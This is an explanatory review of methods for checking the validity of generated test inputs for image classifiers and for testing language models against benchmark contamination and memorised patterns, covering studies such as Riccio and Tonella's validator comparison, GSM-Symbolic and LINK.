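On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. SelfOracle agreed with people about 7 percentage points more often than DAIV. These averages give each dataset equal weight, although ImageNet supplied only 80 of the 1,080 images.

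An agreement rate of 78% is not very impressive here, because most of the images were valid. In the study's detailed counts, the two workers agreed on 914 images and judged 819 of them valid. A program that accepted every image would therefore have agreed with the workers 90% of the time. SelfOracle agreed with them on 81% of these images and DAIV on 70%.

Of the 95 invalid images, SelfOracle rejected 29 and DAIV rejected 40. But 30 of the 95 were house numbers generated by DeepJanus, and the validators rejected nearly all of DeepJanus's house numbers, whether or not they were readable. Of the other 65 invalid images, DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle rejected none.

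The published figures for SelfOracle on DLFuzz's MNIST images are inconsistent. The table above gives an acceptance rate of 85%, but in the detailed counts SelfOracle accepted all 99 images on which the workers agreed. If 85% is right, SelfOracle did slightly worse than the counts indicate.

### Where validators and people disagreed

DeepXplore's MNIST images show that a better threshold would not always help. People found 75 of them readable and 18 unreadable. SelfOracle accepted all 18 unreadable images and rejected 60 of the readable ones. It accepts every image with an error below the threshold, so the 18 unreadable images must all have had lower errors than the 60 rejected ones, and any threshold that accepted the 60 would also accept the 18.

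This is probably because DeepXplore's lighting changes left some pictures almost completely black or white. A VAE trained on white digits against black can easily reconstruct a nearly black picture, but may reconstruct a clear digit on a grey background poorly.

According to the detailed counts, DAIV rejected 59 readable MNIST digits with faint noise from DLFuzz that SelfOracle accepted. The formula for reconstruction probability, which DAIV uses, suggests why. Suppose that noise makes 600 background pixels 0.05 too bright on a scale from 0 to 1, and that DAIV's decoder predicted black with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each pixel then lowers the log probability by 12.5, a total of 7,500. The total squared error is only 1.5, less than turning two black pixels white would add, so a score that sums squared errors would barely change. Riccio and Tonella suggest training validators on images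 with imperceptible noise added, so that they learn to ignore it.

On SVHN, both validators rejected all 46 of DeepJanus's black-and-white digits that people agreed were readable. But only about four of those 46 still looked like a 5, so the tester would have lost very few tests with a reliable expected answer.

The opposite mistake occurred on ImageNet, where both validators accepted every image. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to rebuild almost any combination of edges and textures. The VAEs could therefore rebuild even those SINVAD images that were patchworks of realistic details and did not form an object. DAIV also had no threshold that separated ImageNet well from its outsiders, which were photographs of celebrities' faces. The faces shared so many low-level features with ImageNet photographs that the two datasets' scores overlapped heavily.

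For SINVAD on ImageNet, the workers agreed on only ten of the 20 images and considered six of those valid, which gives the 60% validity rate. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The evidence that both validators accept some invalid images is much stronger than the evidence for how common such images are.

### Valid images that have changed class

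SINVAD's house numbers had a different problem. People considered 90% of them valid and the validators accepted them all, but only 9% of the valid ones still looked like a 5. Based on the workers' answers, about six of the 100 failures that SINVAD reported were misread 5s.

A validator based on the training distribution cannot detect that a 5 has become a 1, because a clear 1 is as typical of house numbers as a clear 5 and should score equally well. Detecting the change requires recognising which digit the image shows, and the test is meant to check whether the classifier can do that. For a 5 that has become a 1, the output "1" is correct and "7" is a mistake, but the tester can only tell by looking at the image or obtaining a new label.

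On average, only 38% of the valid SVHN images kept their label. Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD moves too freely through the latent space because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it does not keep values within the range observed during training. This may explain why 46% of the Feature Perturbations images kept their label on SVHN. But on MNIST the share was slightly lower for Feature Perturbations than for SINVAD, so limiting the range does not solve the problem by itself.

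For this reason, Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 people instead of using automatic validators in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. Their generative adversarial network (GAN) produced 85 misclassified teddy bear pictures when the search took larger steps. Both assessors found 71 of them valid, but only 23 still showed a teddy bear. The diffusion model did far better on pizzas, with all 73 of its pictures valid and 63 still showing a pizza.

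Larger changes did not always make images less valid. Making the initial search step ten times as large raised the share of valid teddy bear images for all three types of generative model. For the GAN, it rose from 74% to 84%, while the share of valid images that kept their label fell from 37% to 32%. A tester who tuned the step size by validity alone would therefore have chosen the setting that changed the class more often.

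### How reliable are the human judgements?

These studies compare validators with human judgement, but people also disagree about which images are valid. Riccio and Tonella discarded every image on which the two workers disagreed about validity, which removed 24% to 32% of each generator's SVHN images. The disputed images were probably harder to read, so discarding them may make the generators look better. For example, both workers accepted only 67 of SINVAD's 100 house numbers, but its reported validity rate is 90%.

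Their rule also counts two workers as agreeing that an image is valid if one calls it a 5 and the other a 6. Such an image hardly meets their requirement that a person can label it with confidence. The study also used only one class from each dataset, so its rates may not apply to other classes. For example, a 5 may be easier than a 0 to turn into a different digit.

In the Mimicry study, Weißl and colleagues also asked people to judge images of house numbers from SINVAD and DeepJanus. People considered 67% of SINVAD's images and 79% of DeepJanus's images valid, compared with 90% and 61% in the earlier study, so the generators' ranking reversed. The later study covered all ten digits, tested a different classifier and let people choose several classes for one image. It also used only ten images from each generator, judged by roughly 20 people. A validity rate depends on all these choices,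 so it is not a fixed property of the generator.

Researchers often measure agreement between people with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much raters agree, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. In the HyNeA study, people judged whether altered ImageNet pictures still showed the original object. Weißl and colleagues report a kappa of 0.336 for these judgements, which is usually considered only fair. No automatic validator can agree closely with all the raters if they agree this weakly with each other.

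Training can help labellers agree. For *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues gave two labellers written criteria and about three hours of training, and the two reached a kappa of 0.69. The labelling task was different, so training may not fully explain the higher agreement.

### Why density can mislead

DAIV assumes that unfamiliar images get lower scores than familiar ones, but models trained on CIFAR-10 may score SVHN house numbers higher than CIFAR-10 images, as Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018. Dola and colleagues say they chose MNIST and SVHN as training data because models trained on those datasets do not have this problem, so their results come from datasets that suit the method.

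A numerical version of Zhang and Wischik's example shows how badly a threshold can fail. A 32 × 32 pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that in the training data these numbers are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the outsiders have the same mean but a variance of 0.25. Apart from a constant, the log density under the training distribution is −½ Σ xᵢ². This averages −1,536 for training images and −384 for outsiders.

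The outsiders therefore score 1,152 higher on average than the training images, whose scores have a standard deviation of only about 39. Almost every outsider scores higher than every training image, so any threshold that accepts the training images accepts the outsiders too. Real pixels are neither independent nor normally distributed, but outsiders can still score higher whenever they vary less than the training data.

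Even a perfect generative model would not guarantee a reliable validity check because, as Le Lan and Dinh point out, density depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose a program stores the square of each brightness value. This loses no information, since taking the square root recovers the original value. But it divides the density at a pixel of brightness x by 2x, which multiplies the density by 5 if x = 0.1 and divides it by 1.8 if x = 0.9.

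Suppose two 784-pixel images had the same density before the change, one with a brightness of 0.1 throughout and the other with 0.9. After the change, the dark image has about 10⁷⁴⁸ times the density of the bright one, although each image looks the same as before. A threshold that accepted both images before the change might now reject the bright one.

Density still has some use, since DAIV does separate digits from clothes, but a good density model is not enough to justify a validator. Someone has to check that low scores correspond to the differences that matter for the task, and human labels are the obvious way to do that.

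SelfOracle's reconstruction error, though not a density, also depends on how brightness values are recorded. Storing their squares shrinks the differences between dark pixels and enlarges those between bright ones. Reconstruction error also fails as a validity check when a VAE can reconstruct nearly anything, as on ImageNet.

### Validators that learn from people

HiL-TV, the validator that Ghobari and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns from human labels instead of relying on the training distribution alone. They developed it with SmartInside AI, a company that looks for faults in photographs of power lines. The company had photographs from South Korea and wanted to know whether its system would work in Canadian weather. It used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs at three levels of intensity, producing 7,623 test images.

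Many of the generated images were unusable. In some, the snow hid the equipment so completely that even an expert could not have found a fault, and in others the snowflakes made no sense. Two labellers removed the obviously bad images, and the researchers discarded the roughly 13% on which the labellers disagreed. The company's experts then checked whether existing damage, such as a cracked insulator, was still visible and whether the diffusion model had introduced any new damage. Only 54% of the images the labellers had agreed on passed both checks.

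HiL-TV compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures. They include the VAE's reconstruction error, differences in texture and whether another network finds the same objects in both images. It then works as follows:

1. People label some of the image pairs as valid or invalid.
2. HiL-TV trains a simple classifier, such as a random forest (a group of decision trees that vote), to predict these labels from the 13 measures.
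3. It accepts the classifier's prediction for every pair on which the classifier is confident enough.
4. People label a few of the remaining pairs, and HiL-TV retrains the classifier. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until every pair has a label.

Ghobari and colleagues also tested HiL-TV on altered CIFAR-10 images that other researchers had asked people to label as "car" or "not car". Across both datasets, its average accuracy against human labels was 97%. Using 13 measures made it 15% more accurate than a validator based only on the VAE's reconstruction error, even before people labelled additional pairs.

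The amount of human labelling needed depends on the images. To reach 96% accuracy, people had to label 19.5% of the power-line pairs but 48.8% of the CIFAR-10 ones. To reach 99%, they had to label 43% and 82.1% respectively. These accuracy figures assume that every human label is correct. At 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the classifier was therefore wrong on about 8% of the pairs it decided itself. That is still better than accepting every pair, which would have been wrong for 19% of them.

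Unlike DAIV and SelfOracle, HiL-TV can learn whether an alteration has changed the right answer. In the CIFAR-10 data, a pair counts as valid only if people gave both images the same label, and the power-line experts checked that the damage was unchanged. But HiL-TV needs an original image for each test, so it cannot judge images that a generator has created from scratch. It also needs new human labels for each kind of data.

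### Recent use of SelfOracle and of language models as judges

*XMutant* (2025), which introduces a test generator, and *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025), which proposes a way to measure the quality of test data, still use SelfOracle to check whether images are valid. Both justify this by citing its high agreement with people in Riccio and Tonella's study. However, SelfOracle classified as valid all 19 MNIST images that people in that study had agreed were invalid, so a high validity rate from SelfOracle is weak evidence that people can read the images. *XMutant* sensibly also asks people to assess validity and label preservation.

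For text, *XMutant* uses ChatGPT to judge whether a sentence is positive, negative, or invalid because it makes no sense. The answers can vary between runs, so the researchers ask five times and average the results. This checks validity and the label together, which DAIV and SelfOracle cannot do.

A vision-language model can judge pictures in a similar way. Detect, the generator by Chen and colleagues, uses one to label the images it produces. Weißl and colleagues suggest using language models to support human assessors on complex photographs, where people often struggle to say what a generated image shows. If the tester sets up the judge to report changed labels separately from invalid images, the judge may also catch cases like SINVAD's house numbers. However, if the judge and the model under test were trained on similar data, they may misclassify the same unusual image in the same way,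 and the test will miss the error.

Some evidence suggests that such judges can agree closely with people. For *GENIUS* (2026), a benchmark for image-generating models, five experts and a multimodal model rated 100 generated images. The correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' was about 0.96 for each of the two image generators. But the ratings measured how well the generators followed instructions, so they do not show whether the judge can tell a readable digit from an unreadable one.

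A judge whose ratings correlate highly with people's can also make systematic mistakes. Suppose people and a judge rate how readable each image is from 0 to 1, and the judge's rating is always 0.1 higher. The correlation is perfect, but if the judge is used to accept images it rates 0.5 or more, it will accept every image that people rated between 0.4 and 0.5. A tester who uses such a judge as a validator should therefore have people label a sample of the images it accepts and a sample of those it rejects, and report the error rate for each.

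## Testing language models whose training data are unknown

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text from a vast collection of web pages, books and code. Few developers publish that collection, so testers cannot examine most models' training data the way they can download MNIST and count its thick, slanted zeros. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites an October 2024 review of 30 prominent models, which found that only nine came with information about how far their training data overlapped with test data.

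A tester therefore can't measure directly whether a question is outside the training distribution. The tester can instead argue that a question is unfamiliar, or construct one that the training text is unlikely to contain. A program that writes an arithmetic question can also calculate the answer, so a functional test may need no human labels, which is an advantage of text over images.

### Contaminated tests

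*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which training data can spoil a test. In test-data contamination, the training text contains the test questions or near copies of them. In task contamination, it contains many other questions of the same kind. A model that has seen 10,000 school maths problems may solve an unpublished one by following a familiar pattern.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much test-data contamination can raise scores. A small model trained partly on three copies of six tests averaged 53.3% on them, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on a similar amount of clean data. The contaminated model still solved only 40% of the problems from a 2025 maths competition, so a model can be trained on a question without memorising the answer.

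Contamination is harder to detect in a model that someone else trained. One method is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to guess it. A model that reproduces the option has probably seen the question. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all reproduced the hidden option less often on newly generated tests than on existing ones.

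Evidence on how much contamination affects the scores of recent models is mixed. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) measured contamination on a set of tax-law questions at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 30% for GPT-4.1. On one type of question, Gemini 3 Pro answered 94.85% correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 85.66%. Newer models are also more capable, which could explain the difference in accuracy. But greater ability should also have helped when the models translated the questions into a logic program instead of answering directly, and there the link between contamination and accuracy was weak. By contrast, none of five leading models tested on *QEDBENCH* (2026), a set of 272 university-level proof problems, did significantly better on the problems whose solutions were available online.

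### Changing the rules of a familiar task

One way to make a task unfamiliar is to change a rule that people normally take for granted, such as counting in tens. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 47 and 35 in base 9, we first add 7 and 5, which makes one nine and three units, so the last digit is 3 and we carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 83. A model that adds in base 10 instead will answer 82.

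In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave four language models two-digit addition problems in bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. Accuracy was much lower outside base 10, and in some cases fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

A model might fail because it misunderstood the instruction about the base. Wu and colleagues therefore also asked for the number that follows a given one, an easier question that still depends on the base. In base 9, for example, the number after 38 is 40. GPT-4 usually passed such checks across the study's 11 tasks, so misunderstood instructions probably don't explain most of its errors.

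Models might also do worse on the new task because it is harder. Base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and numbers tend to be longer in base 9, although only by about 5% for large numbers. Results in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use often, help to rule this out. Numbers are even longer in base 8 than in base 9, and base 16 has more digits than base 11, yet all four models did better in bases 8 and 16. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, though they accept that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10, but it remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

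The choice of sums matters too. If no column adds up to more than 8, the answer has the same digits in base 9 and base 10, as in 12 + 34 = 46. This is true of about 24% of pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers, so a model that always added in base 10 would still get about that share of randomly chosen sums right.

Errors in the answer key are easy to prevent in arithmetic. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) converted maths questions and their solutions to base nine, then checked that each converted answer still represented the original number. A language model also checked the worked solutions for mistakes such as faulty carrying.

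Base 9 is uncommon but not new, and Wu and colleagues say they can never be certain how rare it was in a model's training data. The scores they reported are also out of date. In a later number-base experiment in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem, whatever the base. Either these models learned a more general method or their training data included more arithmetic in other bases, and the scores alone cannot show which.

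### New names and numbers

Another approach keeps the task and replaces the details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 school maths problems from the popular GSM8K collection, turned them into templates and generated 50 versions of each.

In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals and 9 are stacking rings. The rest are bouncy balls, so there are 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables and limits their values so that the answer makes sense. A new version might have 250 toys, with 47 blocks, 60 stuffed animals and 25 rings, which leaves 118 balls.

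Mirzadeh and colleagues checked ten versions of each template by hand. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly, in case the answer key was wrong.

Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions of the questions. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 88% to 82.1% and Gemma2-9b's from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data, and that some of the original questions may have been in that data.

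However, the new versions were also harder. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that the toy template allows totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 balls, so it cannot generate the original problem, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. Larger numbers cause more arithmetic mistakes. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of doing all three calculations correctly was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This difference of 4.5 percentage points is most of the model's 5.9-point drop in score, although the estimate comes from a single template.

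The same analysis found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful because the published scores seem to contain a copying error. Llama3-8b and a version of it trained to follow instructions have identical averages and standard deviations on the new questions, and so do Gemma-7b, one of the three that did worse, and its instruction-trained version.

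A model's score may have dropped even if the difference is not statistically significant. With only 100 original questions, a score of 88% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so a simple comparison could easily miss a fall of 5 points.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran 20 of the models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. It found a significant difference for eight models, where chance alone would produce about one. The size of the numbers accounted for four of the eight.

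Długosz and colleagues then asked the eight models to write short programs, so that a computer would do most of the arithmetic. With this change, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference. The gap between old and new questions also disappeared for one model, phi-2, which suggests that weak arithmetic had caused it. Two other models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, showed the gap only with the original style of prompt and were not much affected by larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the gap in these two models except patterns learned from training data.

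All 20 models are old and fairly small. Newer models can be much better at arithmetic, depending on how they are run. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right when allowed to reason at length and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. A tester who changes the numbers in a question therefore needs to report the reasoning setting along with the score.

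The language of the question also matters. MGSM-Pro, described on Mila's page for Kosei Uemura, applies the template method in nine languages. Changing the digits caused large drops in performance in many of the languages that have little training text.

Templates deal with only one of the two kinds of contamination. A model is unlikely to have seen the problem with 250 toys, but it has probably seen thousands of problems solvable in the same way. The new versions therefore test whether a model can handle unseen examples of a familiar task, as held-out digits do for an image classifier. They may also lose their novelty once published, because later models can train on them.

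### Irrelevant details and ambiguous wording

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added details that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Adding these details lowered scores much more than new names and numbers did. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. The analysis from ICLR Blogposts also found that every model did significantly worse.

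But some of the questions are ambiguous. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $60. Two models left out the donated items and answered $39, which is a reasonable reading of "if". Another question asks what Liam should pay now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview used last year's prices, which is plainly a mistake.

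*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested whether ambiguity could explain the drop in scores when irrelevant details are added to questions. Since the original questions with added details were not public, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each added detail was irrelevant. On the full set, the drop was similar to the one originally reported. On the 117 questions that GPT-5.5 accepted, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by at most 2 points, and none of these drops was statistically significant.

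This is good evidence that those models can ignore a clearly irrelevant detail, but weaker evidence that ambiguity caused all of the original drop. If language models tend to misread the same details, GPT-5.5 may have rejected some clear questions that the other models would have got wrong. GPT-5.5 accepted 12% of the questions, while a second judge, Claude Opus, accepted 36%, and the two agreed only weakly (κ = 0.32). The drop was negligible with either judge's selection, but only human labels would show whether the rejected questions were ambiguous.

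### Composing true statements about seldom-mentioned things

A third approach uses logical rules to produce statements that are true but that few people have written down. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) introduced a generator called LINK, which fills in rules such as this one:

X is allergic to A, and Z is a type of A, and Z is an ingredient of B → X cannot eat B

If A is dairy, Z is butter and B is saag chicken, the result is "If X is allergic to dairy, X cannot eat saag chicken". The reader has to supply the missing link, butter. LINK chooses the values one at a time:

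1. A language model suggests up to 200 values for the next variable, such as dishes that contain butter.
2. A second model removes suggestions that are false or of the wrong type.
3. A third model calculates how likely each resulting statement is, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to successive pieces of text.
4. LINK keeps the least likely 75% of the statements, up to a maximum of 200, and moves on to the next variable.

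The likelihood serves as a proxy for the unknown training data. Like the density of an image, it depends on how the content is expressed, so the comparison is fair only between statements of similar length and format. Choosing one value at a time was also necessary. When the researchers instead asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to use less frequent terms, the resulting statements were no less likely than the models' ordinary ones.

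GPT-4 was 21% worse, in relative terms, at identifying incorrect statements among the unlikely statements than among common ones produced from the same rules. People did about equally well on both. This suggests the unlikely statements were no harder to reason about, although people who look up an unfamiliar dish have an advantage over a model working from memory.

The main weakness of LINK is that its answer key contains errors. People judged only 84% of a sample of its statements to be correct in both their facts and their types of value. Unless testers remove the rest, a model that judges every statement correctly will be marked wrong on about one in six. In one published example, the conclusion is that a person with hepatitis should take sofosbuvir, which treats only hepatitis C. In another, the conclusion is that an organisation with a branch in the Great Lakes Region has an office in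 North America, but Africa also has a Great Lakes region.

A wrong answer about saag chicken could also mean that the model hasn't learned the recipe. A tester can check by asking separately whether the dish contains butter and whether butter is a dairy product. If the model answers both correctly but still gets the original question wrong, it has failed to combine the two facts.

### Memorised patterns or added difficulty?

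A model's score may fall on a new version of a test because the model relied on patterns that fit only the familiar version, or because the new version is harder, ambiguous or wrongly marked. Both explanations can be true, but they often predict different results.

Wrong answers can help show whether a model has fallen back on a memorised method. In an example from *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 had to add 411 and 421200 in base 5. The correct answer is 422111, and ordinary arithmetic would give 421611. The model answered 422211. It had carried correctly into the thousands column but written the wrong hundreds digit, so the error was a slip rather than a return to base 10. This diagnosis works only if the memorised answer differs from the correct one. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024)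 guarantees this for logic puzzles by altering one statement so that the puzzle has a single new solution and stays about as difficult.

Keeping the difficulty the same is not always possible. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) changes maths problems so that the original method no longer works, which tests more strongly whether a model is repeating a memorised solution. But the new problems also require harder skills, so a model may score lower on them either because it relied on memorised solutions or because it lacks those skills.

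Testing a model repeatedly on the same problems can distinguish occasional slips from a missing skill. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score about 50% on the first attempt. After 32 attempts, the first model will almost certainly have solved every problem at least once, while the second will still have solved only half. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 32 attempts at each problem in addition and multiplication, using bases 7 and 10 and numbers of one to ten digits. They found that models with similar first-attempt accuracy could differ greatly in how many problems they eventually solved.

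Training a model on the new version can help show why it failed. If a little training closes the gap, the task was probably unfamiliar rather than beyond the model's ability. *MatheMagic* (2025), which generates maths questions with altered rules, trained a small model on these questions. Accuracy rose by up to 60.6% on the training questions, but training on a single altered rule made the model worse at all the others, so it had not become better at following new rules.

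*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) provides the clearest sign that gaps persist in recent models. It tests models with questions about a database, then replaces some of the values with false ones and repeats the questions. For example, a table might list Lyon as the capital of France. The questions' wording and the steps needed to answer them stay the same, so the second version should be no harder for a model that relies on the table.

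GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on the original and altered tables when it only had to look up one value, so it could follow a table that contradicted the facts. When it had to combine information from several places, its accuracy was 10 points lower with the false values, and on the longest questions it was 19 points lower. Both versions require the same number of steps, so extra steps cannot explain these gaps. The model's knowledge of the real facts probably helped with the original tables and interfered with the altered ones. Stronger models did better on the longer questions, but the gap did not disappear.

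## What failures and passes on generated tests show about generalisation

Suppose that a generator draws a thick, slanted zero and the classifier answers "6". The tester would like to conclude that the classifier also misreads thick, slanted zeros written by real people. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. **The input is valid.** People can read the digit, or a written requirement covers it.
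2. **The expected answer is right.** The picture still shows a zero and has not turned into a 6.
3. **The network caused the failure.** The classifier was misled by the thickness and slant, and not by something the generator adds to all its pictures, such as blurred edges.
4. **Similar inputs could occur in use.** Some of the system's users write thick, slanted zeros.

Each assumption may be false for some of the reported failures. If 90% of the images are readable, 80% of those still show the expected digit, and the generator's blur caused 10% of the remaining failures, about 65 of 100 reported failures are real. The share can be far lower. In Riccio and Tonella's study, only about six of SINVAD's 100 failures on house numbers were images of a 5 that the classifier misread.

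### Ruling out the generator as the cause

Human labels can establish whether a generated digit is readable and which digit it is, but they can't show whether the generator caused the failure, because a network may react to traces left by the generator that people don't notice.

A tester can check whether the generator itself causes failures by passing ordinary held-out images through it without deliberately changing them. With a variational autoencoder (VAE), the tester encodes and decodes each image, then scores the network on both versions. Suppose the network classifies 990 of 1,000 original digits correctly but only 940 of the reconstructions, and people confirm that the reconstructions still show the same digits. Reconstruction alone then lowers accuracy by five percentage points. If the network fails on 12% of the generator's thick, slanted zeros, almost half of those failures might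 have nothing to do with thickness or slant.

A good result on this check is only partly reassuring. The decoder was trained on many ordinary digits and few rare ones, so it may leave stronger traces on the rare ones. Reconstruction can also make an image easier to classify, as when Castro and colleagues' autoencoder thinned thick strokes. A basic generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder, so the tester has to compare its unaltered samples with real images. The two sets may differ in more than the generator's traces.

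A more convincing check is to recreate the failing input without the generator. The tester can write a similar zero with a thick pen and scan it, or draw it as a vector image. If the classifier still labels it "6", the generator's traces probably did not cause the failure. This is slow, but the tester only needs to do it for a sample of the failures.

### Failure counts and failure rates

Even if all 1,000 reported failures are real, their number does not show how often the network will fail in use. That number depends on how long the search ran, and many of the failures may be near copies of each other. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that anyone who has found one misclassified image can easily make many more by changing it very slightly. Yet 16 of the 30 papers they reviewed judged testing methods by unsuitable measures, such as the number of failures found.

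To calculate how much a kind of input adds to the overall error rate, a tester needs to know how common it is and how often the network gets it wrong. If a network fails on 30% of the inputs in a region that holds 1% of the probability, that region adds

0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003

or 0.3 percentage points. The 30% has to come from a random sample of the region. A search for failures would report a higher share, because it keeps the inputs that fail.

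A small increase in the average error rate can still be serious for the people it affects. If the region consists of one person's handwriting, the system misreads 30% of that person's zeros.

### What passes show

Suppose the tester draws n zeros at random from the region and the network reads them all correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

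p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 passes and no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate in the region is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes. If the region holds 1% of all inputs, a failure rate below 1% there adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall error rate.

The limit applies only to the distribution the zeros came from. If a generative model generated them, the limit covers the zeros that model tends to generate, and real zeros may be harder. The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every wrong answer, which is doubtful if the oracle is another network with similar weaknesses.

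The limit does not apply when a search chose the inputs, because each round starts from the previous round's results. Three thousand tests may all be slight variations on one image of a zero. A search that finds no failures might be stronger evidence than random sampling, since it is designed to find them, but only if it is good at finding failures that exist. Testers can check this by planting a known fault in a network, as Dunn and colleagues did with castles and cloudy skies, and running the same search on it.

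A search can find a kind of input that the network often misreads, such as thick, slanted zeros, and a random sample of those inputs can then measure how often it fails on them. If the network misreads 90 out of 300 such zeros, its estimated failure rate on them is 30%, give or take about five points.

### Weighting tests by expected use

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, apply this kind of weighting to robustness tests. They argue that testers waste effort on failures that the system will hardly ever encounter. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and define a network's overall robustness as

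R = Σ p(region) × R(region)

Here p(region) is the probability that an input falls in the region, and R(region) is the probability that the network classifies an input from that region correctly. Testing every region would take too long, so their method looks for regions that are both common and fragile:

1. A VAE's encoder turns each training image into a small bell curve in the latent space. Adding up the curves gives an estimate of how common each kind of image is.
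2. For each test image, the method predicts how fragile the network is nearby. One indicator is how sharply the network's output changes when the pixels change.
3. It multiplies the two scores and uses the images with the highest results as seeds.
4. An evolutionary search makes small changes to each seed's pixels, looking for natural-looking images that the network gets wrong. More common seeds can receive more tests.

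The search never produces a new kind of digit, but the same weighting works for functional tests. The figures in the table are invented and describe a classifier of zeros.

| Kind of zero | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Added to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5% | 0.45 points |
| Thick or slanted | 9% | 3% | 0.27 points |
| Thick and slanted | 1% | 30% | 0.30 points |

The overall error rate is 1.02%, whereas a simple average of the three failure rates would be 11.2%. The overall rate depends heavily on the weights. If the same network is used where 10% of zeros are thick and slanted and 81% are ordinary, its error rate rises to 3.7%.

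Huang and colleagues estimate the weights from training data, which is a serious weakness for testing generalisation. A kind of input missing from the data gets almost no weight, so it barely affects the total even if the network always gets it wrong. The method also takes its seeds from existing images, so it can't start from a picture of an overturned lorry if nobody has collected one.

Records of actual use would give better weights, but nobody can assign a sensible weight to a scenario they haven't thought of. Testers can partly make up for this by setting aside some tests for inputs from incident reports or written requirements, however rare those inputs are, and reporting the results separately.

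### Scoring a test set by generalisation

Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas (2024), in *DeepKnowledge*, tried to measure how thoroughly a test set checks generalisation. Their score is a form of neuron coverage that counts only the neurons they consider responsible for generalising:

1. They run the network on its training data and on a second, shifted dataset without retraining it. For each image, they record which neuron has the highest output.
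2. For each neuron, they turn the recorded outputs into one probability distribution over the training images and another over the shifted ones. They compare these with the Hellinger distance,

   H = (1/√2) √(Σ (√pⱼ − √qⱼ)²)

   where pⱼ and qⱼ are the probabilities in the two distributions. The distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.
3. They keep neurons that have a small distance and that respond most strongly to more images in the shifted data than in the training data. They call these transfer knowledge neurons.
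4. They divide each neuron's outputs into a few clusters. The score is the share of all combinations of clusters that the test set reaches.

The choice of shifted data is questionable. For MNIST, the shifted data were the clothing pictures in FashionMNIST, but a neuron that responds similarly to digits and shirts does not necessarily help the network read unfamiliar digits. The choice also greatly affects the score. When Missaoui and colleagues replaced FashionMNIST with a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, one classifier's score on the same test set rose from 30% to 71%.

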